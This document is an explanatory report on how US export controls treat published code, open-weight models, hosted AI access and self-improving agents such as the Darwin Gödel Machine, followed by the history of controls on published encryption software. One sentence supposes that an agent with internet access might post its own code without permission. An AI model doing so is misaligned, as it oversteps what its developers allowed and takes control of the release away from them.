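# US export controls and publicly available AI software: published code, open-weight models and self-improving agents

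## What do US export controls cover, and when is sharing software an export?

Export controls are laws that let a government require its permission before goods, software or technical knowledge go abroad. Several US agencies administer them. The State Department controls weapons and military services, the Treasury runs sanctions against particular countries and people, and the Commerce Department controls dual-use items, meaning those with both civil and military uses. AI software falls mostly under Commerce, whose present authority comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). A Commerce agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), writes and enforces the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), at 15 CFR parts 730 to 774.

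Under Part 734, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the EAR cover nearly everything located in the United States, nearly everything of US origin wherever it is, and some foreign products that contain controlled US parts or code or that depend on US technology. These items are "subject to the EAR". Most software that anyone may freely obtain and pass on is not subject to the EAR, and this exclusion matters because exporters determine whether the EAR apply before they consider whether they need a licence.

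### The order of questions

BIS gives the order in *Steps for Using the EAR*, a guide to the rest of the regulations. A simplified version follows.

1. Is the item subject to the EAR? An item can be a commodity, software or technology. Items under another agency's exclusive control fall outside, and so does most publicly available software.
2. How does the exporter classify it? The Commerce Control List describes the items that most concern BIS. Each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 5D002 for encryption software. Whatever is subject to the EAR but absent from the list goes into a residual class called EAR99.
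3. Where is it going? Each ECCN comes with reasons for control, for example national security or missile technology. The exporter checks those reasons against the destination on a Country Chart, where an X means that the export needs a licence.
4. Who will receive it? BIS keeps lists of people and companies with whom exporters may not deal, or may deal only under licence.
5. What will the recipient do with it? Some uses, including work on weapons of mass destruction, can trigger a licence requirement even for an ordinary item.

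A licence is BIS's authorisation for an export or other regulated activity. A licence exception is a standing, conditional permission for exports that would otherwise need a licence. Much EAR99 software needs neither when it goes to an ordinary customer in a country without an embargo. But EAR99 items remain subject to the EAR, so the rules on embargoed countries, barred recipients and forbidden uses still apply.

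Published software is not subject to the EAR, so nobody has to classify it, consult the Country Chart or find out who is downloading it. BIS treats software as published, broadly, when it is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Software exported under a licence exception remains subject to the EAR, and the exporter must keep to the exception's conditions. Publication also excludes foreign-made code that would otherwise fall under the EAR because of its US content.

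General Prohibition Seven still bars US persons, a term that here includes anyone in the United States, from supporting certain weapons programmes. The ban applies to a person's conduct, whatever the status of the software, so BIS tells US persons to check it even when their software is public. Encryption software and some files for making guns also have their own rules.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* lists a maximum criminal penalty of 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine for each export control violation. The maximum administrative penalty, as of January 2025, is $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can also deny a violator's export privileges, which bars the violator from all transactions subject to the EAR and bars others from taking part in such transactions with them.

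The doubling rule matters most in the hardware trade. Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update* reports that BIS fined one exporter $252.5 million, twice the value of the transactions, over semiconductor-related shipments to China through South Korea. Free code has no price to double, so the maximum fine for each violation would presumably be the fixed sum. The equivalent figure for military exports is up to $1.2 million. The Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls* quotes a US official who called the financial penalties under ECRA too small to deter violations.

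### Export, reexport and release

For software that remains subject to the EAR, § 734.13 defines an export as a shipment or transmission out of the United States "in any manner". Emailing a program to Toronto or carrying it there on a laptop is an export. Sending the program on from Toronto to a third country is a reexport. The current definitions date largely from a Bureau of Industry and Security rule of June 2016.

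An export can also occur without anything crossing a border. BIS treats the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under § 734.15, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. US citizens, lawful permanent residents and certain protected groups, such as refugees, are not foreign persons.

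If a developer in San Francisco keeps a program's source code in a private repository, giving a copy to a colleague in Berlin is an export to Germany. Showing the code to an Indian citizen in San Francisco is a deemed export to India if that person is on a work visa, but not an export of any kind if they have a green card. Whether the developer needs a licence depends on the code's classification, the destination, the recipient and the use. If the developer makes the repository public and puts no restrictions on redistribution, those questions normally no longer apply.

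The deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code. The University of Washington's *Source Code and Object Code* describes source code as what a programmer writes and saves in a file, and object code as the machine-readable output a compiler produces from it. The rule probably treats them differently because a compiled program can be run without revealing much about how it works. The San Francisco developer could therefore give the compiled program to the visa holder without making a deemed export. Sending the same file to India would still be an export, because the rule on shipments and transmissions covers software in either form.

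Sending or storing unclassified software abroad is not an export if the software stays end-to-end encrypted to a sufficient standard, no third party gets the means to decrypt it, and nobody deliberately stores it in one of a group of restricted countries. Handing over a password or key can require the same authorisation as handing over the file itself, if the person sharing it knows this will lead to an unauthorised release.

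### The parts of an AI agent

An AI agent is a system in which a language model takes actions, such as running commands or editing files, to carry out a task. The questions of whether it is software and whether sharing it is an export have to be asked of each part, because the parts are not all shared together and do not all fit the definitions in the same way.

| Part | What it is | Place in the EAR's definitions |
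|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The numbers a model learns in training, without which its code produces nothing useful | Probably technology |
| Agent code | The program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act; also called scaffolding | Software, usually in source form |
| Prompts | Written instructions to the model | Often part of the agent code; on their own, perhaps neither software nor technology |
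| Tool connections | Code and credentials that let the agent use a terminal, a browser or another service | Code is software; credentials can be access information |
| Hosted access | Use of a model that runs on its developer's servers | Disputed, since no copy of the model changes hands |

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the definitions behind these entries with other things in mind. Software means a collection of programs, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can execute. Agent code easily fits this definition, but weights fit it poorly because they are numbers on which a program operates. Weights fit better under technology, which means information necessary for purposes such as developing, producing or using an item, and which can take the form of models, formulae or tables. A prompt that tells a model to check its work before answering is also information,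 but it is hardly "necessary" for a controlled item, and information outside the definition of technology is generally not subject to the EAR.

Whether hosted access counts as an export came into dispute on June 12, 2026, when Commerce directed the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (2026), an essay on the journal's blog, argues that such access is not a release, because the user gets replies to prompts but never sees the weights or the source code. BIS said in its 2016 rule that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Commerce might answer that foreign laboratories can copy much of a model's ability by distillation, which means training another model on the first one's replies to huge numbers of questions. The essay responds with an analogy to object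 code, which BIS leaves out of the deemed-export rule even though a skilled person can sometimes reconstruct source code from it.

That seems right for the model itself, but less certain for the replies, which do reach the user. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that a single reply could count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop another controlled item. On that theory, it would not matter that the weights stayed where they were.

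President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on September 29, 2026, to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). BIS adopted the new term that November in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule about chips and overseas data centres, and explained the change in a footnote. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported that other agencies have been slower to adopt it. In the BIS rule, "SI" covers what "AI" covered before and does not mean a machine that surpasses human beings.

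### A public self-improving agent

Some agent code has a model rewrite the agent's own program and keeps the changes that score well on a test. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that is a good example because all its code is public. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would change itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the newer system tests each change instead.

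The program starts with one simple coding agent, which consists of a language model with fixed weights, a tool for running shell commands and a tool for viewing and editing files. In each cycle, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent can be picked. The parent analyses the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes a missing feature and writes it into its own code, which produces a new agent. The program tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, then on more if it looks promising. An agent that runs and can still edit code enters the archive even if it scored worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one several generations later.

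After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairs to real Python projects, up from 20.0% at the start. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The additions included better editing tools and a peer-review mechanism. The system did worse when Zhang and colleagues kept the agent that makes the changes fixed, and also when they removed the archive.

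The gains probably somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the same benchmarks guided the search and measured the result. But the improvements carried over to other models, benchmarks and tasks. That transfer may matter more for export control, because someone who downloads the improved agent code can get some of the benefit with a different model.

The Darwin Gödel Machine changed its agents' code, including prompts and tools, but not the model weights. It also could not alter the rules for choosing parent agents and keeping the archive. Zhang and colleagues envisage agents that rewrite their own training scripts to produce new models, but left this to future work, partly because of the computing required. Later projects have loosened other limits. *Hyperagents* (2026) builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine with a system that can modify its procedure for generating improvements,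 and aims to extend self-improvement beyond coding. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which revises its own tools while working on a task.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's code is on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work, in a public repository named "dgm". Zhang and colleagues describe it as open source, which by the usual meaning of the term lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. On those facts, the code counts as published and is not subject to the EAR. The repository never included the main model used in the experiments, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic has not released that model's weights, and users reach it through hosted access. Anyone who downloads and runs the code therefore combines published software with a model whose weights are unpublished.

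Each agent that a self-improvement loop produces is a new program, and it is not public merely because an earlier version was. If a company in the United States runs the loop and keeps the best result to itself, that result is unpublished software. It is subject to the EAR and classified as EAR99 unless an entry on the Commerce Control List describes it.

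## Why is published software outside the regulations, and what counts as published?

The EAR treats public and private agent code differently because § 734.3(b)(3) excludes certain information and software from the regulations. The exclusions cover published material, the results of fundamental research, teaching in an academic institution's catalogue courses, material in patents or from work on technical standards, non-proprietary system descriptions and certain telemetry data. For software, the exclusions that matter most are those for publication, defined in § 734.7, and fundamental research, defined in § 734.8.

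The exclusion reflects how far the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has chosen to use its powers. Under § 734.1(c), Part 734 describes the extent to which BIS has exercised its legal authority, not the limits of that authority. BIS could therefore narrow the exclusion by amending its own rule, within whatever limits the statute and the Constitution set. It already controls some published encryption software, as well as posted files that a machine can use directly to make a gun.

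### The definition of "published"

As of August 2026, § 734.7 (*Published*, in the government's online eCFR) treats unclassified technology or software as published when someone has made it available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". So the public must be able to get the item, and whoever gets it must be free to pass it on. The definition covers both technology and software, so it doesn't matter here whether model weights are one or the other.

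The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then lists five routes to publication after the words "such as", which imply that other routes would also count. Some of the detail below comes from *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of questions and answers that BIS issued when it rewrote the definitions.

- Subscriptions, provided that any individual who wants the material can obtain or buy it.
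- Libraries and other public collections. A library may control access for physical security, for instance to prevent theft. A doctoral thesis that is not readily available in the university library does not qualify by this route.
- Unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar, trade show or similar event that the interested public can generally attend. Even an invitation-only conference can qualify if all technically qualified people are eligible and the organisers choose among them by competence. The organisers must let people take notes.
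- Public dissemination in any form, including posting on a website that is available to the public.
- Submission for publication. An author may send a manuscript, dataset, algorithm or other "representation of knowledge" to co-authors, journal editors, reviewers, conference organisers or researchers doing fundamental research, as long as the author intends it to become public if accepted.

Developers normally publish agent code by posting it on a website. They do not need a licence to post new code, because BIS also leaves outside the EAR any material that the transaction itself makes public. Before publication, a researcher in Boston can send a foreign journal a draft about a new agent, and can probably attach the code. The list of what an author may submit does not name software, but the broad phrase at its end appears to include it.

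According to BIS, copyright does not count as a restriction on further dissemination, and neither do ordinary property rights in a book or a disk. Most open-source software depends on this interpretation to qualify as published, because it is under copyright and its authors license others to copy it.

To count as published under the 2012 text of § 734.7, software generally had to be free or priced at no more than the cost of reproducing and distributing it. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* (2011), an older set of official answers from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), gave the example of technical handbooks that cost about $500 to publish and sold for about $15,000. Selling them abroad was subject to the EAR, although the same information would have been free of control if a public library had held it. The 2016 definition has no price ceiling and expressly includes material that people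 purchase. But BIS described the new definition as having the same scope as the old one, and BIS still expects in its official answers that conference fees will be reasonably related to costs, so the status of an expensive program is less certain than that of a free one.

Some commenters objected to the definition before BIS adopted it. According to the preamble to the rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), one called internet posting a "loophole" because the site might be obscure and the material might stay up only briefly, and another warned of deliberate abuse. BIS nonetheless confirmed that published material is not subject to the EAR.

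Another commenter pointed out that the definition did not cover material posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed and left such cases to other laws, so it is unclear whether stolen code or leaked model weights count as published. The public can get them, but the thief had no right to lift restrictions on sharing them. An example about electronic bulletin boards in the 2011 answers assumed that the owner or originator had uploaded the material.

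These answers show how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) understands its regulation, but they are less authoritative than the regulation itself. *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions*, the BIS web page that lists the 2016 set, includes a notice that nothing on the page creates enforceable rights.

### Research that is not yet public

Section 734.8 extends the exclusion to unpublished technology or software that arises from fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish it. Fundamental research means research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons.

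A university team that is free to publish its agent code, and plans to, can therefore show the unfinished code to a foreign student or send it to a colleague overseas. In one of the 2016 answers, a researcher asks about telling a visiting Chinese expert about unpublished work on advanced ceramics. BIS replies that the researcher probably needs no licence but should assume someone will later debrief the visitor about anything of military value.

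Fundamental research qualifies for the exclusion wherever it is done, including at a company. The company may review a paper before publication to protect patent rights, as long as the delay is temporary. But if it reviews the results to decide whether to keep them as trade secrets, the research does not qualify. Once the company has cleared the results for release without restriction and the researchers intend to publish, the results are outside the EAR, even before anyone posts them.

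The Code of Federal Regulations' *Published* (2024), the official print text of these sections, includes a note that results previously outside the EAR become subject to it once a researcher, institution or company decides to restrict them. BIS applies this even to a researcher who leaves details out of a paper because of security concerns. Only the withheld part becomes subject to the EAR, and earlier exports do not become violations. An AI team that decides its agent is too dangerous to release therefore takes on export obligations that it could have avoided by posting the agent online.

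The exclusion covers the results of research but not everything used to produce them. If a company lends unpublished model weights to a university and forbids the researchers to publish them, the weights remain subject to the EAR even though a paper about the experiment may not be.

Before revising § 734.8 in June 2016, BIS had proposed to describe the results of research only as "technology". Thirty-two commenters objected that this would leave out software or source code, and some argued that researchers may write their findings in a computer language as well as a natural one. BIS agreed and used "technology" and "software" throughout. It refused to add commodities, saying that the policy behind the exclusion applies only to technology and software.

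The rule also added mathematics to the definition of fundamental research and replaced separate tests for universities, federal laboratories and companies with a single test. BIS's definition is shorter than the one in National Security Decision Directive 189, issued in 1985, but BIS regarded the scope as unchanged. It also dropped a proposed condition that researchers be free to publish without delay, after a commenter pointed out that publication is often slow for ordinary reasons. The explicit reference to software is probably the most useful change for agent research, because the main result is often a working program.

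### The reasons for the exclusion

In the 2016 preamble, BIS explained how the definition of "published" works but said little about why published material should be free of control. It did note that the definition closely matches those of four international groups that coordinate export controls, including the Wassenaar Arrangement on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The other reasons come from a Justice Department opinion, scattered official answers and inference from how the rules work.

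**Free speech.** In 1981 the Commerce Department asked the Justice Department about a draft rule that would have required licences for many exports of technical data. Justice's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* (1981) that the draft would place a prior restraint (a rule that forbids speech until an official approves it) on a wide range of protected speech. The draft gave general permission for the results of basic research but not applied research, and it would have required a licence for some university teaching. The office did not believe courts would make a professor get a licence before teaching foreign students something merely because it might help them overhaul certain computer chips. It advised Commerce to limit licensing to exports very likely to cause grave harm.

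This reasoning fits the present rules on papers, teaching and open conferences. It applies less clearly to compiled programs and model weights, because people disagree about whether they are speech. The exclusion also goes further than the office thought necessary. The office accepted that Commerce might require a licence before someone knowingly disclosed data with direct military applications to an adversary, but § 734.7 has no general exception for dangerous published material. The opinion was legal advice within the government, not a court ruling.

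BIS has itself argued that controlling public information is futile, although only about patents. Anyone can take the technology in a patent from the public record and spread it further, so BIS considers it impossible for export controls to restrict access. The argument applies equally well to a program that thousands of people have already copied. It is weaker for a program posted a minute ago, which § 734.7 treats the same way. A government that wanted to keep new code from a foreign rival would have to act before the first posting or very soon after it. That might be difficult, but it would not be futile, as requiring a license for the thousandth copy would be.

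**The needs of science.** Researchers check and build on each other's work, often across borders, and needing a licence for each exchange would slow them down. This seems the best explanation of § 734.8 and of the route for manuscripts. BIS accepts that openness has drawbacks, as its warning about the Chinese visitor shows. But the needs of science don't explain the whole exclusion, because § 734.7 protects a free computer game as fully as a research paper, and § 734.8 does not protect scientific work that researchers keep secret, however important it is.

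**Administrative burden.** Without the exclusion, a volunteer who maintained a free program would have to classify it and consider who was downloading it. Most such programs would presumably be EAR99, so this work would produce few licence applications. This reason is mostly an inference, although BIS listed less regulatory burden among the general aims of the 2016 rule. It is a good reason not to control all public software, but a poor reason not to control a small part of it. BIS already accepts the burden of its special rules on encryption and gun files.

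Some of these reasons would apply less strongly to a control on self-improving agents. If BIS controlled only new agent code, it would avoid much of the administrative burden and, for a short time, some of the futility. But the obvious way to stop a first posting is to require approval beforehand, which the Justice Department warned against in 1981.

### A public agent project, part by part

The Darwin Gödel Machine is a simple case because all its code is public. Other projects release only some parts or attach conditions to the release. The table below covers projects in the United States that contain no special encryption and fall under the Commerce Department's rules rather than the State Department's.

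| Situation | Subject to the EAR? | Basis for the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent code in a public repository, free to redistribute | No | Settled by § 734.7(a)(4) |
| Open weights, free to redistribute | No | Close to settled |
| Download limited by nationality or individual approval | Probably yes | Inference |
| Public download under a licence that limits use | Probably no | Inference |
| Public download under a licence that forbids redistribution | Unclear | Arguments on both sides |
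| Private fork sent to a colleague abroad | Yes, for the private changes, with exceptions for research and submissions | Mostly settled |
| Paid help to a foreign user | Not the service as such, but any unpublished code or technology in it | Settled by BIS answers |
| Hosted service | Disputed | BIS opinions conflict with a 2026 directive |
| Versions that an agent writes on a private machine | Yes, until someone posts them, unless § 734.8 applies | Strong inference |

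*The EAR and Open Source Software*, guidance from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source projects, concludes that publicly posted source code and binaries (object code) are both "published". For source code, this follows almost directly from the definition's wording about posting on the internet. For binaries, the 2011 answers support it, since BIS wrote there that if source code is publicly available, the machine-readable code compiled from it is too. BIS has since removed those answers, but nothing in the current definition suggests that it has changed its position. The Linux Foundation adds that a project with non-standard cryptography may have to take an extra step.

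Only what is in the public repository counts as published. Unreleased features that the developers keep in a private branch are not published, even if they belong to an open-source project.

**Open weights.** A developer who lets anyone download and redistribute a model's weights seems to meet both conditions of § 734.7(a), though this reading relies on general wording because the definition does not name model weights. BIS's later conduct supports this reading. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created a control on the weights of certain advanced models, but aimed it at closed-weight models. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, reports that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the framework and has not enforced it since.

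If a developer blocks downloads from China, or gives the code only to people it approves one by one, the code is not available to the public in the ordinary sense and probably remains subject to the EAR. The wording on subscriptions supports this, because it requires them to be open without restriction to any individual who wants the material. A developer who blocks some nationalities as a precaution may therefore lose the exclusion for published software altogether, and then has to classify the code and comply with the rest of the regulations.

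Requiring an email address probably doesn't stop software from counting as published if everyone who provides one gets access, much as a security desk doesn't stop a library from being open to the public. Approving only qualified researchers is harder to judge. The developer could compare this to a conference that selects attendees by technical competence, which BIS accepts as open. But BIS requires such a conference to let attendees keep their own notes. Developers who approve researchers individually often forbid them to share the files, and that restriction would probably defeat the comparison.

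**Restrictive licences.** Some developers let anyone download a model but forbid certain uses, such as weapons work. The definition of "published" concerns restrictions on dissemination, not on use, so a model under such a licence probably still counts as published. BIS does not address the point in its 2016 answers. If the licence requires users to redistribute the model under the same terms, anyone who accepts those terms can still pass it on.

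On a plain reading, a ban on redistribution is what the definition means by a restriction on further dissemination. But copyright law already forbids people to copy most books and programs without permission, and BIS does not count copyright as a restriction, so a developer could argue that the ban only repeats copyright law. BIS could reply that a book's buyer can lend or resell the copy and freely repeat the information in it, whereas people normally share a program by copying it. A contract that also forbids the recipient to disclose how the program works would be a much clearer restriction. Until BIS settles the question, a developer can be sure of the exclusion only by allowing redistribution.

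A fork is a separate copy of a project that someone changes. If an engineer in Seattle adds a new search method to a fork of a public agent and privately sends the fork to a colleague in Brazil, the engineer exports unpublished software. The parts identical to the public version should remain outside the EAR. BIS has applied similar reasoning to modified designs. In its example, a company adapts a civil aircraft switch for a military aircraft. The technology common to both switches keeps its existing classification, and only the additional technology falls under the military entry.

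The new search method would probably be EAR99, so the engineer would not normally need a licence to send it to Brazil. The transfer could fall outside the EAR altogether if the engineer and the recipient are co-authors who intend to submit the work for publication, or if the code comes from fundamental research.

With a few exceptions, the EAR do not control services as such. A consultant can charge a foreign company to install a public agent and explain its documentation without exporting anything subject to the EAR. This changes if the consultant also writes private code for the client or reveals unpublished technology. In the 2016 answers, BIS tells a professor who wants to advise a foreign maker of very small electronic devices that the work may need a licence, depending on what technology the professor releases.

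In its 2011 answers, BIS went further and treated the use abroad of personal knowledge or technical experience gained in the United States as an export in itself. In 2016 it considered keeping a version of that provision, but decided that the rules on inspection and on spoken or written exchanges already covered such cases. The free-speech argument is also weaker here than for publication. In 1981 the Justice Department concluded that the government could require a licence for technical data that an exporter sends as part of an arrangement to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use technology.

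Letting everyone use an agent on its developer's servers does not publish the software, because users do not receive a copy that they could pass on. Official positions conflict on the separate question of whether such access is an export at all. According to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, Commerce consistently held until 2026 that remote access to software is not an export if the user does not receive technology or source code. The analysis cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014.

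Commerce departed from that position in its June 2026 directive to Anthropic, which treated access through a programming interface as a release. The directive was an is-informed letter, a notice that one company now needs a licence for a named item, use or recipient. Mayer Brown argues that Congress would hardly have been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access, if BIS already had it. This is reasonable evidence but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims. By the end of June, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had challenged the letter in court.

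A service that runs only public agent code on open weights may be in a stronger position. One of the two provisions Commerce cited lets BIS require licences for military-intelligence uses of items subject to the EAR, and published items are not subject to the EAR. This is not certain, because Commerce also relied on its ECRA power to set interim controls on emerging technologies.

### Versions that an agent writes for itself

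When a public agent writes new versions of itself on a private machine, the resulting archive stays unpublished until someone posts it. A self-improvement run adds new material from a language model's replies and keeps or discards changes according to test results, so two people who start with the same public code can end up with quite different agents. A private improved agent may contain features that nobody could obtain by downloading the original. The old BIS answer about compiled programs gives some support to the argument that the improved agents are in a sense already available, because anyone can run the same code. That answer treated programs compiled from public source code as public too, but a compiler only translates what is already in the source code.

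A new version written by a model seems to be treated the same as one written by a person, because section 734.7 has no condition about authorship. The test is whether the public can get the code and pass it on. If the developers set the program to upload each successful version to a public repository, each one becomes published when it appears there. If they release only the best agent, the rest of the archive stays unpublished. An agent with internet access might also post its own code without permission. That would resemble a leak, which BIS has left to other laws.

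The fundamental research exclusion can cover unpublished versions before release, but only if the people running the research intend to publish them. A university group that plans to release its whole archive could probably share the agents with foreign colleagues during the experiment, even if no one has read most of the code yet. A company that waits to see which agents are valuable enough to keep private could not rely on the exclusion, because it has reserved the right to withhold results for proprietary reasons.

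For now, the distinction between published and private code usually makes little practical difference, because most agent code is probably EAR99 and most foreign colleagues can receive it without a licence. That would change if BIS added a licence requirement for self-improving agents to the Commerce Control List, because the requirement would immediately cover private versions but not published ones, unless BIS also amended § 734.7.

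### Restrictions that still apply

The exclusion does not lift the limits in § 734.5 on what US persons may do anywhere in the world. These limits cover certain activities related to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, and certain military-intelligence uses and users. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, notes that ECRA authorises the President to regulate high-risk activities of US persons as well as exports.

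An American engineer who adapts a public agent for a foreign missile programme may need a licence even if every file involved is open source. The same could apply to work for some foreign military-intelligence services. Posting the agent for everyone is different from working for such a user, and BIS does not deny that code is published merely because a weapons designer might download it. BIS can also order a person, American or foreign, not to take part in particular activities, and § 734.5 brings violations of that order within the EAR.

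The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control administers sanctions under its own regulations and embargoes, and the definition of "published" in § 734.7 does not determine what those sanctions permit. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns exporters that they may have to comply with more than one agency's rules. Dealings with particular people, such as a paid contract to customise an agent for a company in an embargoed country, probably carry more risk than a repository that is open to everyone.

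A researcher who posts code in breach of a federal grant or contract may still face penalties under other laws. But BIS states in its 2016 answers that the EAR are not the means of enforcing such agreements and do not restrict a researcher's ability to publish.

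## Why did the government stop controlling published encryption code?

Encryption software is the main case in which the US government has tried to keep controlling software after publication. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The government treated most encryption programs as munitions until 1996, then moved them to the EAR but denied them the exclusion for published software. Between 2000 and 2021, the Commerce Department gave up nearly all its control over published encryption code, though it still controls many unpublished encryption products.

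### Encryption as a munition

Until the end of 1996, the State Department controlled most encryption software under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, which cover items on the US Munitions List. An American who wanted to send a strong encryption program abroad needed a licence from the department, which consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), the agency that intercepts foreign communications.

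In 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program that let people encrypt email and files on a home computer. A friend posted it on American bulletin boards and discussion groups, and copies soon reached other countries.

The US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993. He had not mailed PGP to anyone overseas, so the case raised the question of whether putting a program on a network that foreigners can reach counts as exporting it. Prosecutors closed the investigation in January 1996 without bringing charges, so no court answered the question. By then people around the world had been using PGP for more than four years. The investigation may have discouraged other programmers from posting encryption code, but it did not recover the copies already abroad.

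The controls also treated the same code differently on paper and on disk. In 1994 the State Department decided that *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier containing printed source code, could be exported freely. It classed a disk containing that code as a munition, and the engineer Philip Karn challenged this decision in court. MIT Press published the source code of PGP as a book in 1995.

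The distinction had a practical basis. Someone with the book had to type or scan many pages and correct the mistakes before compiling the program, while someone with the disk could compile it at once. But in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed volumes of a newer version of PGP and rebuilt the program from them. The rule only delayed a determined foreign group, yet it required an American to get a licence before emailing the same text to a colleague abroad.

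### The 1996 transfer to Commerce

On November 15, 1996, President Bill Clinton ordered non-military encryption moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List. In a memorandum that day, published in the White House's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), he cited the growing civilian use of encryption to protect privacy and the market's importance to the US economy. He also said that Commerce could control these products without compromising foreign policy.

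Executive Order 13026, the White House's *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), sets the terms of the transfer. Section 1(c) directs that encryption software "must be controlled because of such software's functional capacity" and not because of any information it may convey. The reasoning is that an encryption machine is useful to a foreign government because of what it does, even if nobody learns anything by looking at it. A program that does the same job is equally useful, so on this view the government should control it in the same way, whether or not its text is public.

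Source code weakens the argument because a cryptographer can read it to learn how a method works, and a computer can run the program compiled from it. The order dealt with this by forbidding Commerce to treat encryption software as "technology", the EAR's term for controlled information.

Clinton also set aside the usual provisions on foreign availability, the extent to which buyers can get a comparable item from outside the controlling country. He declared in the order that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the facts about foreign availability were too sensitive to disclose publicly or have courts review. Commerce could still consider foreign products when deciding on a licence, but did not have to.

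Two rules in the Federal Register (FR), where US agencies publish their regulations, carried out the transfer on December 30, 1996. The Department of State's *Amendment to the International Traffic In Arms Regulations* (1996), at 61 FR 68633, removed encryption items from the Munitions List, except those designed or adapted for military use. The Commerce rule (1996), at 61 FR 68572, came from the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), as BIS was called until 2002. It required a licence to export the transferred items anywhere except Canada and kept encryption software subject to the EAR "even when publicly available".

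BXA kept the distinction between book and disk in the new rule. Printed source code was not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a diskette or CD-ROM was. BXA reserved the option to control printed code that a machine could scan, which suggests it knew the distinction gave little protection.

Under the new rule, making encryption code available online counted as an export unless the developer took adequate precautions to keep it in the United States. BXA would accept a download system that checked that each requesting computer was in the country, warned the person requesting the file about export controls, and obtained an acknowledgement. The developer could use other precautions only with BXA's written approval. An ordinary public website took none of these precautions, so posting encryption code on one counted as an export.

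BXA offered easier terms to companies that supported "key recovery", a design that lets officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's cooperation or knowledge. Until the end of 1998, a company could also export products with keys of up to 56 bits (longer keys take more guesses to break) if it committed to building or marketing products with key recovery. To qualify, the company had to submit a business and marketing plan, which BXA estimated would take 40 hours to prepare, and renew its eligibility every six months. Volunteers who wrote free software had no marketing plan to submit, and few users of a program like PGP would have wanted a version that let officials read their data.

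### The steps of the retreat

BXA and its successor BIS then loosened the controls on published code in stages. The table shows how each rule treated public source code and the object code compiled from it.

| Effective date | Citation | Public source code | Matching object code |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 30, 1996 | 61 FR 68572 | Licence needed, except for Canada or in print | Licence needed, except for Canada |
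| January 14, 2000 | 65 FR 2492 | Licence exception after notice | Unclear |
| October 19, 2000 | 65 FR 62600 | No major change | Licence exception, if free of charge |
| June 6, 2002 | 67 FR 38855 | One exception for all of it, after notice | Same exception |
| January 7, 2011 | 76 FR 1059 | No major change | Not subject to the EAR |
| September 20, 2016 | 81 FR 64656 | Not subject to the EAR after notice | Not subject to the EAR |
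| March 29, 2021 | 86 FR 16482 | Not subject to the EAR; notice only for non-standard cryptography | Not subject to the EAR |

The decisive change came in January 2000, when the Bureau of Export Administration (BXA) issued *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000). The rule put into effect a policy the White House had announced on September 16, 1999. It allowed companies to sell encryption with keys of any length to private customers in most countries, usually after BXA had reviewed the product. Many sales to foreign governments still required a licence.

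BXA did not require a review for public source code. A developer only had to send BXA the code's internet address, or a copy of the code, by the time of posting. Later users did not have to send anything, and foreign products made with the code needed no review. BXA also dropped the requirement to screen downloads. Exports to embargoed countries remained illegal, so a developer could not knowingly email the code to someone in Iran. But BXA stated that posting code for anyone to download did not in itself amount to knowledge of a prohibited export, even though an unknown person in Iran might download it.

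Under the January rule, developers could use this exception only if they charged no fee or royalty for commercial products built with the code. Public code with such a charge fell under another exception, which also required no review. In June 2002, all public encryption source code became eligible for the first exception once the developer had given notice, according to an official answer from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002).

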